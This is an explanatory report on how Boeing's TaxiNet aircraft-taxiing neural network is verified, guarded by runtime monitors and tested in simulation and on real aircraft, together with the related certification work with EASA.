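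Katz and colleagues report guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway and converges to an area near its center. In 2025, Cai, Fan and Bak returned to the same system in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* to reduce the rounding. They used cells about 17 cm wide and 0.47° high. The older method treats the steering command as unrelated to the aircraft's position within the cell, which adds combinations of position and command that can't happen. It then rounds to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues tracked the relationship between position and command, and analyzed two control steps together so they could round half as often.

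| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final area |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | 55 | 661 |
| Relationship kept | 40 | 383 |
| Relationship kept, two steps together | 25 | 240 |

The last column applies to aircraft that start up to 10 m from the centerline and up to 10° off its direction. All three methods proved that after 22 to 26 seconds the aircraft is in a limited area near the center and stays there. The methods analyzed the same aircraft, so smaller numbers mean a tighter guarantee rather than better steering.

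An aircraft can leave the runway and still converge. Starting 10 m out and pointing 10° outward, it would pass the 10 m limit by about 0.4 m even with perfect estimates, because it needs time to turn. Neither property matches Boeing's requirement of 1.5 m.

### A proof and a counterexample for the same network

Adaptive stress testing drove the aircraft off the taxiway, while the generator-based analysis proved that the aircraft converges to the center. Both results concern the Stanford network, although the steering rules differ. They are compatible because the proof covers only images the generator can produce, while the stress test used images with added disturbances chosen to do as much harm as possible.

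Chakraborty and Bansal mapped failures between 100 and 250 m down the runway, including the one caused by the side marking at 110 m, while the generator learned from pictures taken between about 300 and 500 m. If both teams measured from the same point, the two stretches do not overlap, and the proof does not cover the side marking.

Katz and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and measure part of it. They compute the distance from each training picture to the closest picture the generator can produce, which shows whether the generator leaves out things it was meant to learn. This distance doesn't show what the training pictures lacked. Cai and colleagues also restricted the latent variables to values between −0.8 and 0.8, while the generator had trained on values between −1 and 1, so their analysis covers 64% of the possible combinations.

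In other respects the proof is stricter than reality, because it lets the latent variables change freely between steps. The aircraft must therefore handle sequences of pictures that would not occur on a real runway.

### Work since 2025

The earlier generators use latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8 that have no physical meaning, so an engineer can't tell which weather or light a guarantee over that range covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes a generator that uses measurable quantities instead, such as lighting, so a proof over a range of values would apply to a definite range of conditions.

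They tested how well the new generator reproduces pictures of aircraft taxiing and of emergency braking by a car. In both cases it matched unseen pictures more closely than the older generators did, with up to 130 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They ran the verification only on emergency braking, so the paper adds no new guarantee for taxiing. An earlier method had left 38% of the starting conditions for braking undecided, and theirs decided all of them. With color pictures, it decided over 80%.

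The training pictures for the new generator come from runs in which the controller receives the true position. If those runs mostly follow the centerline, the generator could be least accurate far from it, where the taxiing networks also make their largest errors.

The Stanford system has become a standard test problem for verification software. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) both include it, with the taxiing generator and controller combined into one network. The task is to decide whether this network's output stays within a margin of a simpler, piecewise linear model. Solving it helps justify using the simpler model in later analysis, but doesn't by itself prove that the aircraft is safe.

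Two papers from 2025 simplify the network's output instead of its input. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* sorts the estimates into five position bands and three heading bands, which gives 15 states, plus an error state for estimates beyond the looser limits of 8 m and 35°. Such a small number of states is easy to check exhaustively. But the central band extends 1.6 m to each side of the centerline, so an aircraft 1.55 m away counts as centered even though it violates Boeing's requirement.

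*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) also uses 15 states. Its authors trained their network on pictures from their own simulated set-up. The network is based on MobileNetV2, a compact, general-purpose image-recognition design, and takes color pictures of 240 × 320 pixels.

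## Runtime monitors learned from the failures

The best retrained network still failed in 14% of runs. Engineers can also leave a network unchanged and use a runtime monitor to restrict when it steers. The monitor is a program that watches conditions during operation and switches to a safer controller when failure is likely. Engineers can train it on simulated failures, which the Berkeley team had used for diagnosis.

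### The Simplex architecture

The usual arrangement for the handover is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts: an advanced controller, a safe controller and a decision module. In the version that Torfah and colleagues describe for TaxiNet, it works like this:

1. The advanced controller, here the network and its steering rule, steers the aircraft.
2. The decision module keeps checking whether the network is likely to work safely in the current conditions.
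3. If not, the decision module switches to the safe controller. This controller may perform less well, and may only stop the aircraft or ask a person to take over, but engineers have verified that it is safe.
4. When conditions improve, the decision module switches back.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021) trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. The arrangement helps with certification because the safety argument depends on the decision module and the safe controller, which are simpler than the network. The paper discusses the standard ASTM F3269, which has covered this approach for unmanned aircraft since 2017.

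They describe two demands in the draft of its second edition. First, the monitor and the backup must meet the level of assurance that the network's task would normally require. Second, wherever the network operates, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehavior and a backup must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing for some condition, the developers must supply it or forbid operation in that condition.

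### Training a monitor on 500 simulations

Torfah and colleagues learned their decision module from 500 simulated runs, using the Scenic program from the 2020 search. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 m of the centerline in 10 seconds and stay there.

The researchers allowed the monitor only inputs that an aircraft could measure reliably while taxiing, such as weather and time of day. They advise against using the camera pictures or the network's estimates, since a monitor that relied on them could fail along with the network.

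An alert is useful only if it comes before the aircraft strays, so the label for each moment depends on what happened later in the run. The researchers skipped the next five time steps, called the prediction horizon, which should give the safe controller time to act, and checked the ten steps after that. They labelled the moment safe if the requirement held in at least eight of those ten steps, and dangerous otherwise. This threshold keeps a short excursion from counting as a failure. The label for step 20 comes from steps 26 to 35, so an aircraft exactly on the centerline at step 20 can be labelled dangerous.

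They trained a decision tree on these labels. It classifies conditions through a series of simple tests, such as whether it is after noon and whether the sky is clear. A table with an entry for every combination of conditions would have been impractical. Torfah and colleagues calculate that even a coarse division into 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 rain levels, 8 starting positions and the presence or absence of skid marks gives 6,144 combinations. Only the skid marks can change during a run in this division, so 500 runs can cover at most 1,000 combinations, or about a sixth. The tree has to generalize from those to the rest.

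The researchers also gave missed dangers more weight than false alarms, accepting more false alarms so that the monitor would miss fewer situations in which the aircraft left the runway. Suppose 100 training moments end up in the same branch of the tree, and 20 of them are dangerous. If both mistakes count equally, the branch gives no alert, because 20 missed dangers are a smaller penalty than 80 false alarms. If a missed danger counts five times as much, the penalty is 100 for giving no alert and 80 for giving one, so the branch gives an alert. In general, when a missed danger counts w times as much as a false alarm, a branch gives an alert if more than 1/(1 + w) of its moments are dangerous, which is one sixth when w = 5.

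A very large w would remove nearly all missed dangers, but Torfah and colleagues argue against setting w that high because people tend to ignore a monitor that raises too many alarms.

### With and without skid marks

The researchers trained two monitors with different inputs. The static monitor received the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting configuration. It mainly gave alerts between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, so training the decision tree had revealed the shadow problem without anyone inspecting plots.

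With the static monitor in place, the aircraft still left the runway in many simulations near the 1,000-foot markers, where rubber hides the centerline. The monitor's inputs hardly change during a run, so its output is in effect fixed before the aircraft moves. It can't take control from the network for one bad stretch of runway and return it afterwards.

The skid-mark monitor also received information about rubber on the runway, and it considered ten time steps together instead of one. After ten steps over a skid-mark region, it issued an alert, and the safe controller brought the aircraft back to the center. TaxiNet took over again once the aircraft left the region.

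Using ten steps keeps the monitor from raising an alert for every small patch, but the aircraft can drift in the meantime. If a time step lasts one second, an aircraft with the 2 m position error from the earlier skid-mark example would still be within the 2.5 m limit when the alert came. A 4 m error would move the aircraft about 3.6 m over the ten steps, so the alert would come too late.

How well the monitors work overall is unknown. Torfah and colleagues name false alarms and missed dangers as the measures of a monitor's quality, but give no rate for either. Their evidence for the monitors is the pattern of alerts and some example runs in which the aircraft stayed closer to the centerline with a monitor than without one.

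The safe controller was also only a simple mock-up of human control. A real person would have to notice the alert, look at the runway and take over the steering, and the study doesn't test whether five time steps are enough for that. In the simulator, the researchers can look up where the skid marks are, but a monitor on a real aircraft would need an up-to-date map of them or a sensor that detects them. If that sensor were the TaxiNet camera, the monitor would no longer be independent of the pictures.

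### The Collins Aerospace demonstration

Another team in DARPA's program did not need to know what makes the network fail. Collins Aerospace, working with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, built its demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, in which a network finds the centerline in camera pictures. Three of the demonstration's four monitors estimate the aircraft's CTE without the network (Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*).

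| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | adds up the velocity that GPS reports | preferred |
| Computer vision | finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection | when GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | adds up measured accelerations | when neither of the others is available |
| Confidence | checks whether the picture resembles the network's training data | to resume after slowing or stopping |

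The system needs several monitors partly because adding up measurements also adds up their errors. A hypothetical constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s would become a position error of 1.5 m after 30 seconds. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² would become 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 4.5 m after 30. The vision monitor therefore resets the GPS estimate, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate that GPS or vision last supplied.

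A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands normal speed, slow or halt, depending on where it predicts the aircraft will be. Slowing down gives the network's estimate time to improve and the monitors' confidence time to rise, and it shortens the stopping distance. An aircraft braking at 1 m/s² needs 12.5 m to stop from 5 m/s, but only about 3.1 m from 2.5 m/s. If it is pointing 10° away from the centerline, it moves 2.2 m sideways while stopping from the higher speed and about 0.5 m from the lower one. So at low speed the system can wait longer before halting the aircraft, which matters because an aircraft stopped on a runway is itself a hazard.

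To simulate a defect, the team trained one version of the network only on morning pictures and had it steer at 4 pm. They trained another only on afternoon pictures and had it steer at noon. Cofer reports that in both cases a monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

These monitors responded to the aircraft's position and had no rule about the time of day, so they could have caught the same deviation if rubber or dirt on the lens had caused it. A monitor like Berkeley's, by contrast, can give an alert before the network makes its first mistake, but only for conditions its designers included.

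Cofer's presentation shows individual runs and gives no rate of missed dangers or unnecessary stops. Training a network at the wrong time of day also creates a crude defect, and a slight bias might be harder to detect. The vision monitor needs a visible line, so it would probably struggle at a runway intersection or where there are long skid marks, as TaxiNet networks did. Collins used software tools to generate the selector and contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness, but these proofs cover the switching logic, not the accuracy of the sensors.

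GPS and edge detection can be good enough to monitor the network without being accurate enough to steer by. A monitor that only has to keep the aircraft on the runway can tolerate a larger error than a controller that has to stay within 1.5 m of the line. Cofer describes the network as the source of accuracy and performance, and the monitors as the source of safety, but also warns that monitors and backups may be no easier to verify than the network.

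Collins later applied the approach to a Boeing collision-avoidance network, again including an intentionally defective version (Cofer, 2023, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*).

### Combining a monitor with retraining

A monitor can prevent failures that remain after retraining, though it doesn't improve the network itself. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the runs that would fail and raises a false alarm in 20% of the others, and the safe controller always succeeds. The table applies these invented percentages to the measured failure rates of two Berkeley networks.

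| Network | Fails without monitor | Fails with monitor | Runs handed to the safe controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.8% | 4.5% | 51% |
| Specialized | 14% | 1.4% | 30% |

In this example, the original network with a monitor fails less often than the specialized network without one. But the original network hands over control in half of all runs, so retraining is still worthwhile. Most handovers with the specialized network are false alarms.

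Each retraining also calls for a new monitor. Fremont and colleagues removed most of the trouble with shadows by retraining, so a monitor learned from the original network's failures would keep giving needless alerts on clear afternoons.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out an extreme case of the trade-off between safety and availability, in which a monitor that warns on every input makes any network safe but useless.

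NASA's work on ACT provides a realistic example. One of the rules in He and Schumann's monitor allows the system to operate only between 9 am and 2:30 pm. This excludes the dim mornings and most of the afternoon shadows, but it also rules out more than half of the period from 6 am to 6 pm. The rule may still be too permissive, since they report that performance drops after 2 pm.

In other situations, their design preserves more availability by switching between two networks before it resorts to a backup. One network performs better overall, and the other is less sensitive to dirt on the lens. If the monitor detects dirt in a critical part of the picture, it switches to the less sensitive network. Another rule limits how often the system may switch, so that control doesn't alternate rapidly between the two.

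Several of He and Schumann's rules use the network's own estimates. For instance, one rule is that the aircraft should not be far to the right of the line and pointing further right for more than 10 seconds. If the network wrongly places such an aircraft near the center, this rule will not catch the problem. They also include a navigation signal, such as GPS, to improve the monitor.

### Failures a monitor can miss

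A monitor trained on failures can miss failures whose causes were absent from its training data. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a detector to predict from the camera picture when the Stanford network was going to fail. When the detector gave an alert, the aircraft slowed down, and if the alerts continued, it could stop completely. In another version, the system responded to alerts by steering with GPS instead. Both versions reduced the set of unsafe starting positions. On one test runway, however, yellow lines caused the steering network to fail, and the detector predicted these failures poorly because none of its training runways had yellow lines.

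Running the detector also slowed the control loop from 33 to 25 cycles per second. At 5 m/s, the aircraft rolls only about 5 cm further in each cycle, so the missed failures matter much more than the delay.

The Berkeley monitor has a similar gap at night, since the Scenic program samples only daytime runs. A decision tree still produces an output for any hour. If its only split on time is at noon, it treats 10 pm the same as 3 pm.

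One remedy is to combine monitors that check different things. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that check operating conditions, monitors that check whether an input differs from the training data, and monitors that check whether the network itself behaves abnormally. It compares them on a network that detects runways during landing. Berkeley's monitors check operating conditions, while Collins's confidence monitor checks for unfamiliar pictures. A check for unfamiliar pictures might catch yellow lines that nobody thought to list as a condition.

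A correct alert doesn't help if the safe controller can no longer prevent the failure. For example, an aircraft already rolling toward the grass may not be able to stop in time. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) addresses this by restricting normal operation so that a safe fallback is always available. In one of its simulations, a drone that loses its vision while landing can still abort and fly away. The paper also tests the method on a simulated taxiing aircraft.

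Researchers are still trying to improve the monitors. Torfah and Seshia, who worked on the 2021 study, also co-wrote *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes monitors that take more account of context. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. Their design aims to improve performance by having the learned components and the monitors exchange information, while keeping the formal safety guarantees.

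## Tests on real aircraft and real images

Nearly all the published evidence about TaxiNet comes from X-Plane. There is no known published test of the Berkeley team's four networks on an aircraft or on photographs of a real runway. Boeing and its partners ran related software on aircraft, first for DARPA and later for a separate automated taxi project. The public accounts of those tests describe what the aircraft did but give no error figures.

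### The DARPA exercise on a small aircraft

In the first phase of Assured Autonomy, teams from Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and the contractor SGT connected their tools to two Boeing platforms. In January 2020, DARPA listed these as an "Iron Bird" X-Plane simulation and a small test-bed aircraft. An iron bird is usually a ground rig built from an aircraft's working systems. DARPA didn't give the aircraft's type, but it was probably a modified Cessna, because Inside Defense listed one among Boeing's test platforms after interviewing the program's manager, Sandeep Neema.

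The live exercise was a taxi test on the ground, and DARPA reports three results:

- The software detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it.
- It detected noise or an obstruction in the camera feed and stopped the aircraft until it was safe to continue.
- It detected anomalies that could make a learned component misbehave, and the aircraft kept operating safely.

These results concern the monitors and their responses, not the accuracy of a steering network. DARPA doesn't mention TaxiNet in its account. It lists centerline tracking as one of the problems the teams worked on, but doesn't say how closely the real aircraft followed a line or whether a network was steering it.

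It also leaves out the number of runs, the weather and the rate of false alarms, so the exercise shows that the monitors can work on an aircraft but not how reliably. Even with ten successes in ten attempts, the failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Neema said the technologies needed important further work before they could be deployed in the real world. The second phase was to cover more hazards and make the tools more robust to changes in the environment.

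Boeing's 2020 paper on the evaluation, *Towards Assurance Evaluation of Autonomous Systems*, covers runtime monitors from three partner teams, both in a simulator and on real platforms. One of the best-known demonstrations from this phase is a set of Collins Aerospace videos in which the company's monitors correct a deliberately defective network on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. Collins doesn't say whether the aircraft in the videos is real or simulated.

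### A measure of confidence for taxiing

The published numbers in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) all come from a commercial flight simulator, although the paper describes its test case, an unmanned aircraft system from an industrial partner, as a real-world autonomous aviation system. The researchers used screen captures instead of camera images and took the true cross-track error (CTE) from the simulator's internal variables. They worked at KBR, SGT's parent company, with funding from Assured Autonomy.

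Like Boeing's TaxiNet, the network estimates CTE and HE from pictures taken by a wing-mounted camera. But it has around 100 layers, compared with 24 in the Boeing network that Kadron and colleagues describe.

The aircraft had to stay within 2 m of the centerline, an objective that the industrial partner worked out with professional pilots. Asaadi and colleagues wanted to know, at each moment of a run, how confident one could be that the aircraft was meeting it. Their model calculates this probability as follows:

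1. It divides the width of the runway into nine bands, seven of which lie within 2 m of the centerline.
2. A set of 280 decision trees examines the camera picture and gives each band a probability.
3. A separate check looks for pictures unlike the training data. If it finds one, the model no longer treats the picture as good evidence of the aircraft's position.
4. The model also takes into account where the aircraft probably was a moment earlier and what the network estimated then, since those estimates determined the steering.
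5. Adding up the probabilities of the seven middle bands gives the assurance measure.

The model can also forecast about two seconds ahead without new images, in six steps of a third of a second each. These forecasts normally become less certain with each step.

In one simulated scenario, the model was about 95% confident that the aircraft was within 2 m of the line. The researchers counted the requirement as violated once the probability of being outside that range reached 30%. They chose this threshold with their partner to avoid both runway departures and frequent stops. If the probabilities are accurate, the threshold amounts to treating a missed violation as about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

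They then compared the model with the network's own CTE estimate. The table shows how often each one correctly classified the aircraft's distance from the line, both when it was more than 2 m away and when it was within 2 m.

| Network's training conditions | Test conditions | Outside 2 m: network | Outside 2 m: model | Within 2 m: network | Within 2 m: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
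| Clear and overcast afternoons | clear, 10:15 am | 87% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | overcast, 7:30 am | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

The network trained only in clear weather missed 99% of the violations under overcast skies. It almost always estimated that the aircraft was within the limit, whether or not it was. The same network missed 80% of the violations on a clear day, so unfamiliar weather can't fully explain the misses. Asaadi and colleagues suggest that its estimates may be biased in these conditions.

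The model did much better, but it had trained on about 37,000 pictures from the same simulator. On a real runway, its decision trees would receive unfamiliar pictures, as would the network. The researchers chose a form of model that spreads its probability evenly when its inputs differ from the training data. With nine bands, an even spread puts only 2/9, or 22%, of the probability outside the 2 m limit. That is below the 30% threshold, so complete uncertainty would not by itself count as a violation, and another part of the system would have to slow or stop the aircraft.

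Asaadi and colleagues report that, beyond the simulator study, they deployed a display of the measure in the partner's system to inform the safety observer crew. They don't report any measurements from its use.

### "Real" images that came from a simulator

Some descriptions of the smaller TaxiNet networks are easy to mistake for accounts of real tests. Katz and colleagues describe a network trained on images from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B, taxiing at 5 m/s down runway 04 at Grant County International Airport. Julian and colleagues trained this network, and they specify that the Cessna was simulated in X-Plane 11. Cai and colleagues show "real images" next to artificially generated ones, but X-Plane almost certainly rendered the "real" images, since the generator learned from X-Plane pictures.

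Researchers rely on the simulator partly because of cost. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) describes another network called TaxiNet, which the researchers trained themselves for an industrial partner's prototype. They collected the images in X-Plane, again with a Cessna 208B on runway 04, to avoid the expense of operating a real aircraft. They considered the simulator's graphics and dynamics accurate.

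By 2026 the name was also used for a task without images. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "Boeing Taxinet" is an environment in which a program turns an aircraft left or right in steps of 5°, or keeps its heading unchanged. The safety rules use heading error and distance from the centerline directly, with limits of 20° and 0.8 m. Results in this environment concern the choice of safe steering actions and don't measure how well a network interprets runway images.

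There also appears to be no published comparison of a TaxiNet network's errors on simulated and real pictures. Researchers could make one without letting the network steer. A pilot could drive an aircraft along a runway while a camera recorded pictures and a precise satellite positioning system recorded CTE and HE. Researchers could then render the same positions in X-Plane, for the same time and weather, and give both sets of pictures to the network.

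The useful result would be the signed difference between the two estimates for each pair, because a constant bias on real pictures would keep the aircraft off the centerline.

### Why simulated results may not carry over

Fremont and colleagues used the same 30-second simulation for all their experiments, before and after retraining. The improvement from 55.2% to 86% therefore shows that the network got better at steering from X-Plane's images. On a real runway, both the images and the aircraft's response to steering would be different.

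X-Plane calculates the brightness of each part of a scene from its models of the sun, clouds and surfaces. A real camera also sets an exposure, which it may lengthen at dawn so that the picture is as bright as one from midday, but with more noise. Sunlight in the lens can produce glare, and rain can leave drops on the glass. A network could therefore do better on real images than in X-Plane at some hours and worse at others.

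Small differences in how the camera is attached could matter as much as the light. Turning the camera slightly to one side changes the picture in nearly the same way as turning the whole aircraft, so the network can't easily distinguish a crooked camera from a heading error. If the real camera pointed 2° further to the side than the one in the simulator, and this was counted as 2° of heading error, the illustrative Stanford steering rule would make the aircraft settle about 1.2 m from the centerline. Boeing's limit is 1.5 m. The camera is always in the same place in X-Plane, but a real wing flexes and vibrates, and a mechanic may remove the camera and put it back.

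Real runway surfaces also differ from simulated ones. The simulator that Asaadi and colleagues used includes centerlines of varying quality, some partly hidden. Real pavement also has cracks, filled joints, puddles and traces of old paint, some of which form long lines that a network could confuse with the markings. Engineers can add these features to a simulator only if they think of them.

The aircraft's movement is another source of error, even if every image is accurate. Crosswinds, tire friction and steering delays can make a real aircraft respond differently from the simulated one. Such differences would weaken the result of the fault localization test, in which the controller passed every run when it received the true CTE and HE. Because that test used X-Plane, engineers would need to repeat it on the aircraft with precise position measurements.

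For some tasks, designers can make a simulation harder than reality. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) did this in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* for a system that learns to keep two aircraft apart. They trained it on a simplified two-dimensional version of the task that was more conservative than the original, so that an aircraft could carry out the system's solutions. The system sends the airplane a series of waypoints to follow. They tested it in a detailed simulator and then on a full-scale airplane.

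Osipychev and Margineantu, both at Boeing, had co-written the 2020 TaxiNet paper, but this was a test of a different system. Its approach would be hard to copy for TaxiNet because, while a designer can add a safety margin to the distance between two aircraft, no single change reliably makes a runway image harder in every way that matters. Darkening the image, for example, would prepare a network for dawn but not for glare.

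To show with 95% confidence that a retrained network leaves the runway in fewer than 1% of runs, researchers would need 299 real-aircraft runs with no departures from the runway. At 30 seconds each, the runs would take about two and a half hours, plus the time to reposition the aircraft. Covering different weather and times of day would be harder, because researchers cannot control when conditions such as stratus clouds at 8 am occur. A pilot would also have to take over before the aircraft left the runway, so the researchers would have to decide which of the interrupted runs would have ended off it.

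### Which failures could happen on a real runway

The failures at the runway intersection are among the most likely to occur on real runways too. Where two runways cross, international practice is usually to continue the markings of the more important one and interrupt those of the other. An aircraft on the less important runway therefore has no centerline to follow for a stretch, as in the simulation. Because the paint is missing, a network that uses only the current image would have the same difficulty even with a better camera.

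Long skid marks are also plausible on a real runway. Torfah and colleagues found that skid marks in X-Plane hid the centerline near the 1,000-foot markers. Pilots aim to land near those markers, so real tires leave rubber there too. The rubber would hide more or less of the line depending on traffic and on when the airport last cleaned the runway, so X-Plane's marks could be too dark or too light for any particular airport.

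Failures caused by the camera's viewpoint should also carry over fairly well to real aircraft, because they depend more on geometry than on rendering. A real camera near the edge of the runway would have the same restricted view that caused the Stanford network to fail in Chakraborty and Bansal's tests. With the camera on the right wing, starting on the left should still help, though how much might depend on the lens.

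The shadow failures probably have a counterpart too, but not necessarily in the afternoon. Runway numbers give the approximate compass heading in tens of degrees, so runway 04 points roughly northeast. In the afternoon, an aircraft heading that way has the sun behind it and its shadow ahead, where the camera can see it. If the Berkeley team used this runway, that explains why the shadow appeared after noon. An aircraft taxiing in the opposite direction would have its shadow ahead in the morning, so a rule that bans operation on clear afternoons could miss the problem on another runway.

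Real shadows are too sharp for the problem to disappear. The sun is about half a degree wide, which blurs the edge of a shadow from a wing 3 m above the ground by only a few centimetres. Runway centerline stripes are at least 30 cm wide, so the shadow's edge would still look sharp next to them. A real network might still learn to ignore shadows if its training pictures included enough of them, as the retrained Berkeley networks did in simulation.

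The early-morning failures are harder to extend to real aircraft because they depend on how X-Plane renders dim light. A real camera's automatic exposure might remove much of the problem, but an aircraft heading northeast in summer faces roughly toward the sunrise, so the camera might have trouble with glare at the same hours. A morning failure on a real runway could then have a different cause from the one in the simulator.

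Stray markings could mislead a network on a real runway, but the specific failure at Grant County depends on whether the real runway has the marking that X-Plane shows, in the same place. Simulated scenery can include paint that an airport has since removed, or lack paint that it has added.

The 2020 live exercise included a physical camera fault similar to one NASA had simulated by placing a black square over part of the picture to represent dirt or an insect. DARPA reports that the monitors stopped the aircraft when the camera feed was noisy or obscured. Because the aircraft stopped, the exercise didn't show how the network would have steered if it had kept going. A small spot near an important part of the picture may also be harder to detect than a covered lens.

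### Boeing's automated taxi tests in 2025 and 2026

Boeing later tested an automated taxi system on a single-engine Cessna Caravan at Moffett Field, part of NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Boeing (2025) described the tests in June of that year. They covered two technologies. "Digital taxi" gives the crew written instructions and maps instead of spoken directions from air traffic control. "Auto taxi" combines those instructions with sensor data to steer the aircraft between the gate and the runway.

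The Caravan taxied back and forth on a runway with a pilot, a flight test director and two Boeing engineers aboard. Other engineers in a nearby trailer entered air traffic control instructions into the system. The crew confirmed each instruction, then either followed it manually or switched on auto taxi. The airfield had what Boeing calls pristine conditions, so the team re-created the activity of a normal airport digitally.

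According to NASA, the aircraft followed the digital instructions to the runway without additional pilot inputs. This tested the whole system on a real aircraft, but neither NASA's account nor Boeing's gives the Caravan's distance from the centerline, the number of runs or how often the pilots had to intervene. Boeing was still analyzing the data when it published its account. It planned more laboratory and field tests, and said it might later test the system on a commercial jetliner.

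*NASA Modernizes Commercial Airline Systems* describes further field tests with Boeing, in which aircraft followed digital routes autonomously while researchers monitored sensors that look for vehicles or other aircraft in the way. In a March 2026 test at Ames, the sensors detected a vehicle on the runway as a Boeing aircraft prepared to land. NASA says that the digital taxi system reduced the workload of pilots and controllers, but gives no measurements of the reduction and no detection rate for the sensors. The next step is to combine the sensors and the digital taxi system in a simulated air traffic control environment.

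None of these accounts links the system to TaxiNet. The aircraft is the same type that researchers simulated for the Stanford network, but Boeing could have used the same test aircraft with different software.

### Certification work with the European regulator

The link between the Caravan tests and machine learning comes from the *Aviation Week* article *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, in which Warwick reports that Boeing conducted the tests under a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The project aims to establish what regulators should require of artificial intelligence that affects safety.

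Boeing's announcement of the partnership describes a two-part system. A learned perception subsystem detects and classifies objects and markings in its field of view, and a control subsystem operates the nosewheel steering, thrust and brakes under the pilot's oversight. Boeing's TaxiNet is much narrower, since its network only estimates CTE and HE for steering along a centerline. A perception system that also identifies objects and several kinds of markings can fail in more ways, but engineers can check more of its outputs. For example, if the system reports where it has found a centerline, an engineer can compare that position with the image.

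The partners are assessing two ways of operating the system. EASA's concept paper on machine learning includes the system as a use case, alongside one that guides landings by camera. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA Discusses Autonomous Operations in New Artificial Intelligence Paper* reports that the planned system would receive taxi clearance from ground control by standard radio. The Caravan tests used digital instructions instead.

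The concept paper covers EASA's Level 1 and Level 2 applications, in which artificial intelligence assists people or works with them. This fits Boeing's description of a pilot who oversees the system. The pilot's oversight affects what counts as safe enough, because a pilot who can brake when the aircraft drifts provides some of the protection that would otherwise have to come from a runtime monitor and safe controller. But that protection depends on the pilot noticing the drift in time, so a certification case would need evidence about the pilot's reactions as well as the network's errors.

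The agenda for a conference that EASA (2025) held in Cologne that August names the project BEACON and describes it as an investigation of an AI-based auto-taxiing system. Margineantu was one of the four presenters. His involvement links the two projects' teams, but doesn't show that BEACON reuses any TaxiNet software. No public report of BEACON's findings has been found. EASA was still working on its rules for AI at the time, and the conference included an update on them.
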